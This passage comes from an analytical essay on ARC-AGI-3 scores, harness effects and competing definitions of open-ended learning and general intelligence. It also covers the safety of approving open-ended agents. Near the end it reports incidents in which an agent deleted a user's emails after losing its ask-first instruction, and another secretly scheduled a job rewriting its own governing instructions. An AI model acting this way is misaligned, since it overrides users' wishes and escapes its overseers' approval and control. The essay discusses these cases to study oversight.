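| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own run) |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The two columns differ in the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that the official harness limited its model's performance. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, that harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI's two settings kept the reasoning and summarised older material instead of cutting it off. Chollet replied that testers may use general settings available to every customer if they report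 the settings and the cost, but may not use a harness made for the benchmark.

Some evidence supports his distinction. When researchers at Duke University built a harness around a few known games, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game, but stayed at 0 on another game with the same harness. Most of the skill in the first game evidently came from the researchers. Letting a model keep its reasoning between moves is different because this gives it no outside information about the games. A person who forgot every thought between moves and had only a page of notes would also do badly.

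ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September, reports results on the 55 semi-private games under two harnesses. The Standard harness let Astra carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness also let it keep its hidden reasoning and compress long histories.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
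|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* highlights the last row, where Astra, with reasoning set to "none" and the adapter on, beat its own best standard score by 34 points. TNW also warns against the widely shared comparison of Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8, because they come from different harnesses. The like-for-like difference, from 7.8 for Sol to 62.7 for Astra, is still a very large improvement in about two months.

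TNW's headline goes too far, however, because the adapter can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI's similar settings brought GPT-5.6 Sol only to 38.3 per cent. Whether 62.7 or 99.9 is the better figure depends on what counts as the agent. If the agent is the model alone, its memory should be limited to what it writes down, but if it is the product people use, the memory features are part of it. Chollet's formula applies to either one, so it doesn't determine which to test.

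### Whether a near-perfect score shows efficient learning

The evidence for efficient learning is strong when efficiency is measured by experience within the game. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, quoted in OpenAI's launch announcement, described this as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". ARC Prize had expected that even an AI able to finish a game would need far more exploration than a person. It now finds that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do.

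Astra's notes also suggest that it learnt the rules during play. It invented a shorthand for each game to record where the objects were, what each control did and which steps should come next. One entry lists the turn number, the player's position, what the player is carrying (nothing) and the direction the player faces. In a separate run where it could write code, it began a maze game with a program for finding routes, then added programs for combat and for guards on patrol as it needed them. A system that was only recalling memorised solutions would have little use for these notes or programs.

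The test is weakest on priors, because OpenAI chose Astra's training data and the test doesn't measure how much of it resembled these games. Astra could need half as many actions as a person and still score lower under Chollet's formula if it started with much more of the solution. To limit this possibility, the foundation designed the semi-private games to differ from the public ones and doesn't publish them, though it accepts a small risk of leaks because it has to send them through the companies' own servers. A developer could still generate thousands of other games with hidden rules and train on those. In its April paper, the foundation calls this a form of overfitting and says that its official leaderboard discounts such gains "to the extent possible". People also bring prior knowledge, since many of those tested had presumably played video games.

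According to the April paper, the reasoning of AI models was tied to what they already knew, and machines capable of highly efficient adaptation were still well out of reach. If Astra had no special preparation, its score is strong evidence against that claim, at least for small games with fixed rules. If it had practised extensively on similar games, the score mainly shows that practice can prepare a model for this kind of task too. Only OpenAI has the information to settle this, but an outside examiner could make progress by testing the same model on a kind of task that nobody had reason to practise.

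A count of actions also doesn't show what the system has learnt. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) accepts that comparing models with humans gives useful evidence about behaviour, but argues that it doesn't show whether a model formed the same abstractions as a person or revised the same hypotheses. *PotARCin* asks a related question about ARC-AGI-1, which is whether a model that gets the right answer can use the same rule again in closely related problems. The later levels of ARC-AGI-3 partly test this, because they reuse what the earlier ones taught.

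Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted and another $5 for each one they completed, so Astra cost roughly 19 times as much per game as a person who completed it. ARC Prize suggests that the energy used by the brain is a closer comparison, and estimates it at 0.067 cents a game. But that compares the brain's energy alone with a commercial price that also covers hardware and staff, which makes Astra look less efficient than it is.

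None of this spending lowers the score, and it wouldn't lower a score under Chollet's formula, which counts only information. It would matter a great deal under Goertzel's efficient measure. ARC Prize handles this by reporting cost beside the score instead of combining them. Its competitions also set a hard limit, which its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* gives as $50 of computing for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each.

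ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation but says "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Under its definition, an AGI must be able to learn every skill that people can learn, at least as efficiently as they do. It said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove that a system had met this standard. The position is consistent, because a system could match people in 55 small games and still learn to cook or run a business far more slowly than people do. But because the definition covers every human skill, there is always another skill to test, and the foundation has said that the gap it measures is by definition a moving target. Someone who regards Astra as an AGI could fairly ask which results would be enough.

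ARC Prize's games have fixed rules, involve no chance, and each have an end that the designers chose in advance. ARC Prize is therefore now considering how to test whether a system can improve itself and produce open-ended innovation, where no designer has decided beforehand what the system should discover.

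## Learning without a fixed end

An ARC-AGI-3 game ends when the player completes the last level. Human learning doesn't seem to have such an end, because people, and societies even more, go on to problems that nobody had posed before. Researchers call this kind of learning or invention open-ended. *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea in AI to a 1969 paper by Reader. He argued that nobody could prove a machine intelligent by comparing its performance with a person's task by task, because people can master an infinite range of tasks and the comparison would never finish.

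The term has since become popular. Sigaud and colleagues found more than 200 machine learning papers from 2022 that used it, but very few that tried to define it. At least three different ideas share the name.

### One name for three ideas

The oldest comes from artificial life, a field whose researchers simulate evolution on computers. Their simulations tended to settle into a fixed state or a cycle, while biological evolution kept producing new forms, and they wanted to know why. Several of them listed requirements for open-endedness. Cisneros (2023), in *Unsupervised Learning in Complex Systems*, quotes Maley's 1999 list: unbounded diversity, selection, continuing new adaptive activity, and niches that arise within the system. *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (2024) notes that the field still has no agreed way to measure open-endedness.

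Sigaud and colleagues reduce these lists to one requirement. An observer considers a process open-ended if, at any time, it will later produce something new to that observer. Such a process has to produce infinitely many different things, but counting upwards does that, and so does a robot that sets itself target speeds of 5, 7.5, 8.75 kilometres an hour and so on, each halfway between the last target and its top speed of 10. Sigaud and colleagues call such cases simplistic. They suggest relying on observers who demand something substantially new, or requiring new kinds of goal and not just new goals, so that the robot would have to move on from running to jumping. They concede that even the kinds of goal could vary in trivial ways.

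*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) focuses on the agent instead. Researchers usually treat learning as the search for a solution, so an agent that has mastered the board game Go can stop. In continual reinforcement learning, the best agents never stop learning. To define stopping precisely, Abel and colleagues choose a set of fixed ways of behaving, called a basis, which might contain every possible setting of a neural network's weights. An agent learns when experience makes it switch from one member of the basis to another, and it stops learning if it settles on one member for good.

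Whether an agent is still learning therefore depends on the basis. Suppose an agent presses the left button on odd days and the right button on even days. If the basis contains only "always left" and "always right", the agent switches every day and never stops learning. If the basis also contains "alternate", the agent has behaved the same way from the start and has learnt nothing. Abel and colleagues prove that every agent fits infinitely many such descriptions, and claim only that an agent behaves as if it were searching through a basis.

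Sigaud and colleagues object that an agent can satisfy this definition by switching forever among a few old policies, as the button-presser does. They add that a changing environment may not require endless learning. If a game alternates between two sets of rules, an agent with enough memory can learn both and stop learning, while an agent that can remember only one set has to relearn the rules at each switch. On their view, only a supply of truly new challenges forces an agent to keep learning. Without such a supply, an agent in a stable environment could eventually learn enough to achieve any later goal at the first attempt.

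In *Open Ended Intelligence*, Weinbaum and Veitas (2015) object to definitions that presuppose an agent with goals. They use "open-ended intelligence" for the process in which an agent, its world and its goals take shape together, as when a baby who can't yet speak clearly learns to talk. They argue that general intelligence starts with forming problems, well before solving them. They accept that their concept can never be "spoken of clearly", and it doesn't specify anything an examiner could measure.

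### Novel and learnable to an observer

The most widely discussed formal definition comes from Google DeepMind. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, agree with Sigaud and colleagues that novelty depends on an observer, but they say more exactly what the observer does. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on, which can be anything from scientific papers to successive versions of a program. The observer has seen the first t of them and uses a statistical model to predict a later one, X_T. The loss, ℓ(t, T), is a number that shows how bad the prediction is. The system is open-ended for this observer if it meets two conditions:

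Novelty: for every t and every later T, there is a still later T′ with E ℓ(t, T′) > E ℓ(t, T)

Learnability: for every t < t′ < T, E ℓ(t′, T) < E ℓ(t, T)

Here E is the expected value, which averages over any randomness in the system. Novelty means that an observer who stops learning will always find some later artifact harder to predict. Learnability means that an observer who keeps watching gets better at predicting any given artifact.

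Hughes and colleagues illustrate this with a research student who reads the papers of another laboratory in order. With invented numbers, the student's losses might look like this:

| Papers read so far | Loss on paper 30 | Loss on paper 40 | Loss on paper 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| 20 | 10 | 20 | 30 |

The losses increase along each row, which is novelty, and decrease down each column, which is learnability. A student who knows only Newton's mechanics would find Maxwell's equations hard to predict and quantum mechanics harder still, but learning each theory would make the next easier to predict.

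The definition doesn't require the artifacts to be interesting, because Hughes and colleagues leave this to the observer's choice of loss. For example, a student who studies a paper's method and ignores its typeface has a loss that counts only errors about the method. The observer has to fix the loss before knowing anything about the system. Otherwise the student could ignore the papers, invent a private line of research and declare the laboratory open-ended because of that research.

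Observers can disagree about whether a system is open-ended. If a machine keeps designing aircraft, a mouse may find every design new but can't learn from any of them. A student of aerospace engineering finds them both new and learnable. An alien who knows far more about aircraft understands each one but is never surprised. Hughes and colleagues suggest that all reasonable observers might eventually agree if their predictions come to resemble Solomonoff induction, which weights hypotheses by simplicity and is the method AIXI uses. But no program can carry out Solomonoff induction in full, so real observers may keep disagreeing.

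Real observers also have limited time, so Hughes and colleagues add a time horizon, τ. A system is finitely open-ended if it meets both conditions for all artifacts up to τ, and infinitely open-ended if it meets them however large τ becomes.

### Televisions, Go and an encyclopedia

A television that shows random noise is the standard test for definitions of this kind. Curious agents rewarded for every failed prediction tend to keep watching it, because each screen differs from the last. Suppose an observer predicts the brightness of one spot on the screen by averaging what it has shown so far. If the noise has a variance of 1, the expected squared error after t screens is 1 + 1/t, or 1.1 after ten screens and 1.01 after a hundred. The error keeps falling as the observer sees more screens, so the television is learnable. But at any given t, every future screen is equally hard to predict,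 so the television is not novel.

If somebody keeps switching the television to arbitrary, unrelated channels, each change can surprise the observer, but the television is no longer learnable because earlier channels give no information about the next one.

AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, passes this test if the observer is an expert human player and the artifacts are successive versions of the program. Later versions play winning moves that a professional would rarely consider, and experts who study earlier versions improve against the program. The result depends on the observer. Someone who already knew the perfect strategy would never be surprised, and an average player would eventually be unable to learn more from the program's unusual style.

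Abel and colleagues use Go as an example of a task that an agent can finish, while Hughes and colleagues use it as an example of open-endedness. The two descriptions are compatible because they apply over different time horizons. Go has a finite number of positions, so there is a limit to how well anyone can play it, but a human expert who watches AlphaGo train may never see it reach that limit. An open-ended system can also leave gaps in what it explores. Other researchers found strategies that even amateurs can learn and that beat reimplementations of AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo.

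Open-endedness can end in two ways for a person reading Wikipedia articles in order from easier to harder. At first the articles are both novel and learnable, because knowledge of one topic helps with the next. Once the reader's memory is full, having read more articles no longer helps, and the articles stop being learnable. For example, a reader who has forgotten what a derivative is will struggle with an article about the chain rule. If the articles cover only a narrow subject, such as elliptic curve cryptography, the reader will understand all of them before running out of memory, and they will stop being novel.

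Hughes and colleagues apply the definition to several AI systems as well.

| System | Observer | Verdict | Why it stops, or never starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Expert Go player | Open-ended | The program can outrun the player's ability to learn |
| AdA, an agent that learns tasks in a simulated 3D world | Person predicting its new abilities | Open-ended for about one month of training | The tasks and the network are too limited |
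| POET, a population of agents, each paired with an evolving terrain | Person studying the terrains or the agents' skills | Open-ended for a limited time | The agents can eventually solve every possible terrain |
| Language model trained on a fixed body of data | Anyone who can model that data | Not open-ended | Nothing new is left once the observer has learnt the data |

A language model can still appear open-ended to a human observer, as Wikipedia does, because no person can model a large part of the internet. Hughes and colleagues accept this, but say that the model's limits become visible when the observer narrows the focus, for example to tasks that require planning.

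### A random walk passes

A process that nobody would call creative also meets both conditions. Toss a coin every minute, and add a dollar to a balance for heads and subtract one for tails. An observer who knows the balance after t tosses and wants the smallest squared error can do no better than predict that it will stay where it is. The expected loss is then

E ℓ(t, T) = T − t

The balance is novel because the loss grows with T, and learnable because the loss falls as t rises. After 10 tosses, the losses for predicting the balance at tosses 30, 40 and 50 are 20, 30 and 40. After 20 tosses, they are 10, 20 and 30. The research student's table has the same numbers, although the student was learning physics and the observer of the balance learns only its current value. By this definition, the coin tosses are open-ended at every time horizon, so they rank above AdA.

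Changing the loss does not necessarily help. Hughes and colleagues give an alternative version of their definition, in which novelty means that the observer needs more and more bits to describe later artifacts. The balance also meets this definition, since the observer needs about half a bit more each time the distance T − t doubles. *The use of knowledge in open-ended systems* (2024) instead calls a process open-ended if it keeps adding propositions to an individual's theory of the world, and a record of the balance adds one every minute.

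Hughes and colleagues don't discuss random walks, even in the appendix on the subtleties of their definition. In the main text they say taking the expected value "collapses" uncertainty that comes from pure chance. But with squared error, the expected loss still contains the variance. This causes no problem with the noisy television, because the variance is the same for every screen, but in a random walk the variance accumulates.

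Hughes and colleagues come closest to an answer in another appendix, where they say it may be useful to subtract an estimate of pure chance from the loss. If the observer subtracts all the chance between toss t and toss T, no loss remains and the balance is no longer novel. But mutations are also largely random, so even a biologist who knew every rule of evolution could not predict which species will exist in ten million years. If the observer subtracts that uncertainty too, evolution may fail the test, although Hughes and colleagues want their definition to include it.

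If the artifacts are the individual tosses instead of the balance, the process is as dull as the noisy television, because every toss is equally uncertain to the observer. The tosses and the balance contain the same information, so the verdict here depends on how somebody chose to describe the process.

### Information that raises reward

In *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, Zhu and Van Roy (2026) offer a different argument that novelty and learnability are not sufficient for open-endedness. An agent can keep producing novel, learnable policies without getting better at anything. They define open-endedness by the information an agent needs to improve.

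Zhu and Van Roy's definition applies to bandits, problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action, such as pulling the lever of one of several slot machines, and receives a reward. The agent doesn't know in advance what each machine pays on average. They define the bit-equivalent of a reward level as the least information about the machines that would enable the agent to earn that much on average. An environment is open-ended if some agent can keep raising the bit-equivalent of its reward in proportion to time.

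Ordinary bandit problems don't qualify as open-ended learning. Suppose there are eight machines and each always pays its own fixed amount, a number with infinitely many decimal places. A single pull gives the agent infinite information, but almost all of it is useless, because three bits are enough to name the best machine. Infinitely many unrelated machines aren't enough either, because the bit-equivalent after T pulls is at most log₂ T, which is about 10 bits after a thousand pulls and 20 after a million.

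Zhu and Van Roy also construct an environment that passes, the "insatiable" bandit. It works like an infinite row of switches, all initially off. Each switch adds a fixed but unknown amount to the reward while it is on. The amounts average −1 with a standard deviation of 1, so only about one switch in six increases the reward. An agent that knows nothing should leave them all off and earn zero. The average reward it can earn grows with every switch it learns about, reaching about 8 a round if it knows the first 100 exactly and about 83 if it knows the first 1,000.

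An agent using Thompson sampling, a standard method, fails here because it tries to learn about every switch at once and turns on far too many. An agent that considers only the first 100 switches does well for a while, but can never use more than 100 bits. The successful agent considers a few switches first and widens the range as it learns. Zhu and Van Roy prove that a suitable schedule for widening exists, but the designer has to supply it. The same result holds in a version where every reward is 0 or 1, so rewards can stay within fixed limits.

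Unlike the loss table, this definition reflects the fact that nobody gains a useful skill by watching coin tosses. But it can't formally rule out a random walk, because it covers only environments that stay the same between actions. Zhu and Van Roy list this as a limitation.

### XLand and AdA

The best-known attempt to build open-ended learning is DeepMind's XLand, a simulated world. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes the first version, in which software generates three-dimensional landscapes and multiplayer games. The researchers trained successive generations of agents. Each generation learnt partly from the best agent of the previous one, and the training tasks changed as the agents improved. They report that the final agents failed completely on only a small percentage of the tasks held back for testing, and that humans found those same tasks impossible.

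*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) introduced AdA, short for Adaptive Agent, and XLand 2.0, a richer world. Each task now has rules for how objects react. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might vanish and a purple cube might appear. The software can hide some or all of these rules, so the player has to experiment, and a wrong combination can use up an object the player needed.

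AdA learns at two speeds. During training, reinforcement learning slowly adjusts the weights of its neural network over billions of steps. Within each task, AdA learns quickly over several trials of 10 to 40 seconds. The world resets between trials but AdA's memory doesn't, so it can find out how objects react in one trial and apply that in the next. AdA develops this fast learning because training over a vast number of tasks rewards networks that use their memory well.

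Most randomly chosen tasks are too easy or too hard for AdA to learn from, so the researchers filtered them. One filter compares AdA's score on a new task with the score of a player that does nothing, and discards the task if the comparison suggests that AdA can't learn from it. Another keeps an archive of the tasks on which AdA seems to have the most room for improvement, and replaces the least useful one whenever it finds a better one. The tasks in the archive become more complex as AdA improves, without anyone planning their order in advance.

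The researchers tested AdA on tasks that were not in its training, including some designed by hand. It worked out hidden rules within minutes, without any change to its weights. In a study, trained human players took a comparable time. Larger networks, longer memories and more varied training tasks each improved AdA's results.

XLand 2.0 allows more than 10⁴⁰ tasks. Hughes and colleagues give a figure of 25 billion, possibly because the researchers drew a large pool of tasks in advance. Either is far more than any person could play. Yet Hughes and colleagues conclude from the published results that AdA's progress started to level off after about a month, and that AdA would almost certainly no longer be open-ended with ten times as much computation. The number of tasks is therefore a poor guide to how long learning can continue. If billions of tasks combine the same objects and reactions,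 an agent may soon have nothing new to learn from them, just as it would from counting upwards.

The open-ended process was AdA's training, which ended when the researchers stopped it. Like the novice from the first section, who can learn any job, the finished AdA still learns new tasks quickly. But its memory is wiped after each task, so unlike the novice, it can't build on what it has learnt.

### Systems that set their own tasks

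Newer systems use language models to decide what to try next. Hughes and colleagues describe Voyager, which plays the video game Minecraft. A language model proposes increasingly difficult tasks and writes programs to carry them out, and Voyager stores the programs that work so that it can combine them later. The model's weights never change. FunSearch, another of their examples, found new results in pure mathematics by having a language model write variations on computer programs and keeping the best. The Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025 applies a similar evolutionary idea to agents that improve themselves. Such systems need a reliable way to tell success from failure, which Minecraft and mathematics provide but many other fields don't.

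It is hard to establish whether a system of this kind is open-ended because the definitions concern its behavior over unlimited time, which, as Sigaud and colleagues point out, no one can observe. Some researchers instead argue that their system meets a definition. *ROTATE* (2025) presents a way to train agents to cooperate with unfamiliar teammates and argues that the method satisfies the definition of Hughes and colleagues. Others measure novelty over a limited period.

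*Measuring the Creativity of Frontier LLMs in Automated Research* (2026) does this for language models that run research projects by repeatedly changing a program's settings. One of its measures is the share of attempts that differ from everything the model tried before. Under the strict version, an attempt counts as new if any setting has a new value. Under the coarser version, it counts only if the model changes a setting, or a combination of settings, that it hasn't changed before. Suppose a model makes ten attempts, nine that each try a new value for the same setting and one that changes a different setting. All ten count as new under the strict version, but only two do under the coarser one. Using the coarser version is much like choosing a more demanding observer.

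Another measure in the same paper is whether an idea departs from existing knowledge. An idea doesn't count if the model's written reasoning bases it on a particular paper or project and stays within what that source supports. This is closer to what people mean by invention, but it depends on the model reporting its sources accurately, and a model may omit one that influenced it.

*Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026) finds that human judgement is still the most reliable measure of novelty, though it is too slow for large samples. Software can measure how far apart two solutions are in meaning, but this risks mistaking a superficial difference for a new method. The researchers therefore use software only to find the most similar human solutions, then ask a language model to rate the novelty of the agent's approach from 0 to 4. Hughes and colleagues had suggested using both people and language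 models as observers.

People may also supply some of the novelty. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) reports interviews with people whose AI agents post on Moltbook, an online community for agents. The users who most valued novelty for its own sake had the agents with the most varied output. One of them worried that conversations would become "a circular thing" and produce nothing new. Interviews with a few users can't show that their efforts kept the agents' output varied, but the finding fits Sigaud and colleagues' point that an agent that accepts goals from people has an easier task than one that must discover every new goal alone.

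### Whether superhuman intelligence has to be open-ended

Hughes and colleagues claim that any artificial superhuman intelligence must be open-ended, and that training on ever more data will not be enough to produce one. Their argument has five steps.

1. A superhuman intelligence can do a wide range of tasks at a level that no human can match.
2. People and societies gain new knowledge and technology through open-ended invention.
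3. A superhuman intelligence must therefore be capable of open-ended invention too.
4. A model trained on a fixed body of data is not open-ended, because its output holds nothing new for an observer who has learnt that data.
5. A superhuman intelligence must therefore create new knowledge for itself, by proposing ideas and testing them against evidence.

The step from 1 and 2 to 3 is less secure than it looks, because a "wide range" of tasks need not include invention. A machine could be better than any person at medicine, engineering and law as they stand today, and never add anything to them. Hughes and colleagues could reply that discovery is among the most important things people do, so a machine that can't make discoveries is not superhuman. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the conclusion true largely by definition. It also doesn't specify how long the machine must keep making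 discoveries. If AdA was open-ended for a month, a machine that made discoveries for fifty years and then stopped would also be finitely open-ended, and many people would still call it superhuman.

Defining open-endedness relative to an observer raises a separate problem. Hughes and colleagues regard humans as the most important observers, and a system is open-ended for humans only while they can learn from what it produces. A machine whose discoveries were too advanced for anyone to follow would be like the aircraft designer watched by a mouse. It would not be open-ended for any human, even though it might be the most intelligent thing on Earth. The claim that superhuman intelligence must be open-ended can therefore hold only if another observer counts, such as the machine itself. Hughes and colleagues allow a system to be its own observer, and say that it may still be open-ended for itself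 when it no longer is for humans.

Other researchers support step 4. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) argues that systems trained on hand-designed challenges hit a "learning wall" because the supply is finite. But Hughes and colleagues themselves name two exceptions. First, developers retrain their models on new data, including data from the models' own interactions, so the data is not really fixed. Second, a model responds to whatever its user gives it, and could in principle keep combining old ideas without end if something outside it checked which combinations were valid.

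They argue that nobody is likely to efficiently collect everything a superhuman intelligence needs into one dataset in advance, because people seldom record how ideas develop, including the failed attempts. They don't say this is impossible. Their argument is a forecast about what is practical, made in 2024 alongside a prediction that progress from passive data alone would soon level off. Developers now also train models on attempts that the models generate themselves, so later progress is weak evidence either way.

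Even if the whole argument succeeds, it shows that superhuman intelligence requires open-endedness, not that open-endedness defines general intelligence. Hughes and colleagues describe AlphaGo as open-ended but not general, and language models as general but not open-ended. They add that a general AI built only to pass as human in conversation would not need to produce anything new once it had succeeded.

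### Approving a system that keeps changing

Novelty also makes a system harder to approve in advance. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* by Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), a position paper first released in 2025, develops this point from Hughes and colleagues' definition. Suppose an examiner studies a system until time t and then approves it, so that the examiner's knowledge is fixed from then on. The novelty condition means that the system will always go on to produce something less predictable than what came before. For example, an examiner of a machine that makes scientific discoveries can't know whether one of them will help somebody make a dangerous pathogen.

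Sheth and colleagues express this with an estimate of risk, R, the harm the examiner expects from an artifact given what the examiner knows at time t. An artifact is acceptably safe if R is at or below a threshold ε. Approval fails if one artifact is acceptably safe but a later one is not. Their formula uses the examiner's estimate at time t for both artifacts, so it describes a danger the examiner can already foresee. The more worrying case is a later artifact that looks safe at time t because the examiner has no idea what it will be.

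Unpredictable output is not necessarily harmful. AlphaGo's moves, for example, surprised experts but harmed no one. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that a definition based on novelty and learnability can't by itself show that a system will drift away from human values. But the definition does imply that examining an open-ended system once is not enough if the system has the power to do harm.

The learnability condition offers some help, because an examiner who keeps watching will predict better. In the random walk, an examiner who looks only at the start has an expected loss of 1,000 for toss 1,000, while one who looks again every ten tosses never has an expected loss above 10. This works because each toss moves the balance by only a dollar, but neither condition limits how far an open-ended system can move between examinations. If its work becomes too difficult for people to understand,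 looking more often will not help. Hughes and colleagues point out that the system then becomes unsafe and is no longer open-ended for its human observers.

The incidents that Sheth and colleagues cite come from systems that are not fully open-ended. In one, an agent built with OpenClaw, software for running AI agents, started deleting a user's emails. It had been told to ask first, but it lost that instruction when it compressed a long history to save memory. An agent with a fixed goal could make the same mistake, so the incident is weak evidence about novelty. In a case closer to their concern, an OpenClaw agent reportedly scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to the file governing its behaviour, and nobody noticed for two weeks. Anyone who had approved the agent before the change would have approved different instructions from those it was now following.

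## Where the two conceptions agree and where they part

Under certain assumptions, every system that achieves a wide range of goals has to learn. But not every system that keeps learning ends up achieving goals, unless we also assume that it uses what it learns. If both claims held without these assumptions, the choice between the learning and goal-achievement definitions would hardly matter.

### Why success in unknown environments requires learning

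Legg and Hutter based their informal definition on ten statements by psychologists, many of which stress learning and adaptation. They infer from this emphasis that an intelligent individual doesn't fully know its environment and has to cope with situations nobody could anticipate, which requires learning.

Suppose that only pressing the left button is rewarded in half of all environments, and only pressing the right button in the other half. Each environment lasts 100 rounds and gives a reward of 0.01 for every correct press, and the two kinds look identical at the start. An agent whose presses never depend on what has happened so far averages a total reward of 0.5. An agent that tries the left button once, and switches if it gets nothing, scores 1 in the first kind of environment and 0.99 in the other, an average of 0.995. Any agent that averages more than 0.5 must therefore let its experience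 affect its actions.

The argument assumes that environments that look alike but call for different actions carry much of the weight, that these environments last long enough for the agent to benefit from the evidence it gathers, and that "learning" means only acting differently after different experiences. Universal intelligence satisfies the first two assumptions unless someone deliberately chooses a reference machine that violates them. Goertzel's measure may not satisfy them, because an examiner can put all the weight on a thousand known jobs and tell the agent which one it is doing. The expert from the first section would then get a perfect score without being able to learn anything.

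Even where the argument works, it doesn't require endless learning. The agent with the two buttons has nothing left to learn after its first press. The argument doesn't require efficient learning either. Suppose an environment spreads a total reward of 1 evenly over ten million rounds, and an agent earns nothing until it has mastered the task. An agent that takes a million rounds to master it earns 0.9, while one that takes ten earns 0.999999. By contrast, in the earlier example of a quick and a slow learner, Chollet's formula gave the quick one a score 8,000 times higher.

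Chollet's measure cannot be turned into a goal measure by choosing the right environments, because it depends on what a system knew beforehand as well as on how it behaves. An environment could set one unfamiliar task after another and reward early success at each. A high score there would require quick learning, but it would still depend only on behaviour. Two systems that behave identically, each learning a task from ten examples, must have the same universal intelligence. Under Chollet's formula, one can still score nine times as high as the other because the other had practised similar tasks.

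### The child and the adult

For Legg and Hutter, whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult depends on how long each has to deal with a task. Their formal model defines an agent as a rule for acting after any possible history, so a child and the adult she becomes follow the same rule, but the adult has a longer history. To compare the two, an examiner has to start both on a new task and treat the adult's experience as built into her rule. The adult then does better wherever that experience is relevant. The child can overtake her only if the task lasts long enough and the child learns faster or lacks some bad habit. For example, an adult who speaks French will be ahead in the first week of an Italian course, but a child with a better ear may be ahead after ten years.

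Psychologists describe this contrast using Raymond Cattell's distinction between fluid intelligence, a flexible ability to deal with new problems, and crystallized intelligence, the knowledge and skills a person has acquired. An adolescent may have as much fluid intelligence as an adult but less crystallized intelligence. Legg and Hutter remark that the distinction captures two different notions of what "intelligence" means, which suggests that the disagreement isn't only about time.

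When the examiner has already chosen the task, a long enough test settles the comparison between the child and the adult. But a teacher who calls a child bright may be thinking of jobs that don't exist yet. Legg and Hutter's definition covers those jobs because it averages over every computable environment. An examiner with a narrower scope has to choose which future tasks to count, and that choice may favour the child or the adult however long the test lasts.

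### Learning that serves no goal

A machine that learnt a new language every month but never spoke to anyone would earn nothing in an environment that rewards translation, even though it could translate better than any person. It lacks a disposition to use what it knows. If it pursued whatever task was rewarded, its learning would bring reward when the task required something it had learnt. Zhu and Van Roy's definition of open-ended learning includes this link between learning and reward, since it counts only information that enables an agent to earn more reward, but the definitions based on novelty do not.

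The two conceptions can also agree when a goal can never be completed. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) urge researchers in that field to study agents that keep adapting, and not only agents that find a solution and stop. Agents that keep adapting can still pursue reward. The paper quotes the field's standard textbook, in which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto explain that an agent always tries to increase its reward but need not ever reach the maximum. A doctor who wants to cure as many patients as possible, while new diseases keep appearing, has one goal and never runs out of things to learn. Abel and colleagues don't say how to measure such a learner's progress when there is no best solution to compare it with.

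### Where the goals come from

Goal-achievement definitions start with a goal that is already specified. Weinbaum and Veitas, who think intelligence begins with forming problems, object that this leaves out how an agent comes to have goals. They consider whether a "universal goal" covering every possible goal could solve the problem, much as Legg and Hutter's weights cover every computable environment. They call the idea absurd because any actions that served some goals would harm others. For example, an agent cannot keep a door both open and closed.

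Legg and Hutter's measure avoids this contradiction because the agent never pursues all the goals at once. The agent is rewarded for opening the door in one environment and for closing it in another, and it learns from the reward which environment it is in. Legg and Veness's AIQ test ran every sampled program a second time with the rewards reversed, and agents that learn from reward still scored above zero.

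Weinbaum and Veitas also complain that the model treats the environment as fixed apart from what the agent does to it. When two people meet without knowing each other's aims, their aims may take shape during the encounter, and they may form a friendship or a business partnership that neither was pursuing at first. Legg and Hutter can include the other person in the environment, but the reward still has to come from a rule set before the meeting.

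A defender of the goal measure could reply that achieving a broad goal often requires an agent to form problems of its own. Someone who wants to make a profit, for example, must first work out for themselves what people lack. This is a good reply for intermediate goals, but it doesn't explain why the agent wants profit in the first place, and a person may decide halfway through life that profit was the wrong thing to want. Legg and Hutter's agent cannot revise its aim, which is always to collect reward. Legg and Hutter don't consider this a real limit, because an environment can reward anything.

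### What a reward can express

That reply assumes Sutton's "reward hypothesis", which holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximizing the expected total of a single number that the agent receives. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when this is true. They represent a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, and between gambles that lead to different histories. A reward that depends only on the latest step can express those preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms.

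| Axiom | What it requires | A goal that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | A verdict on every pair of outcomes, even if only that they are equally good | Promoting both justice and mercy, with no way to compare them |
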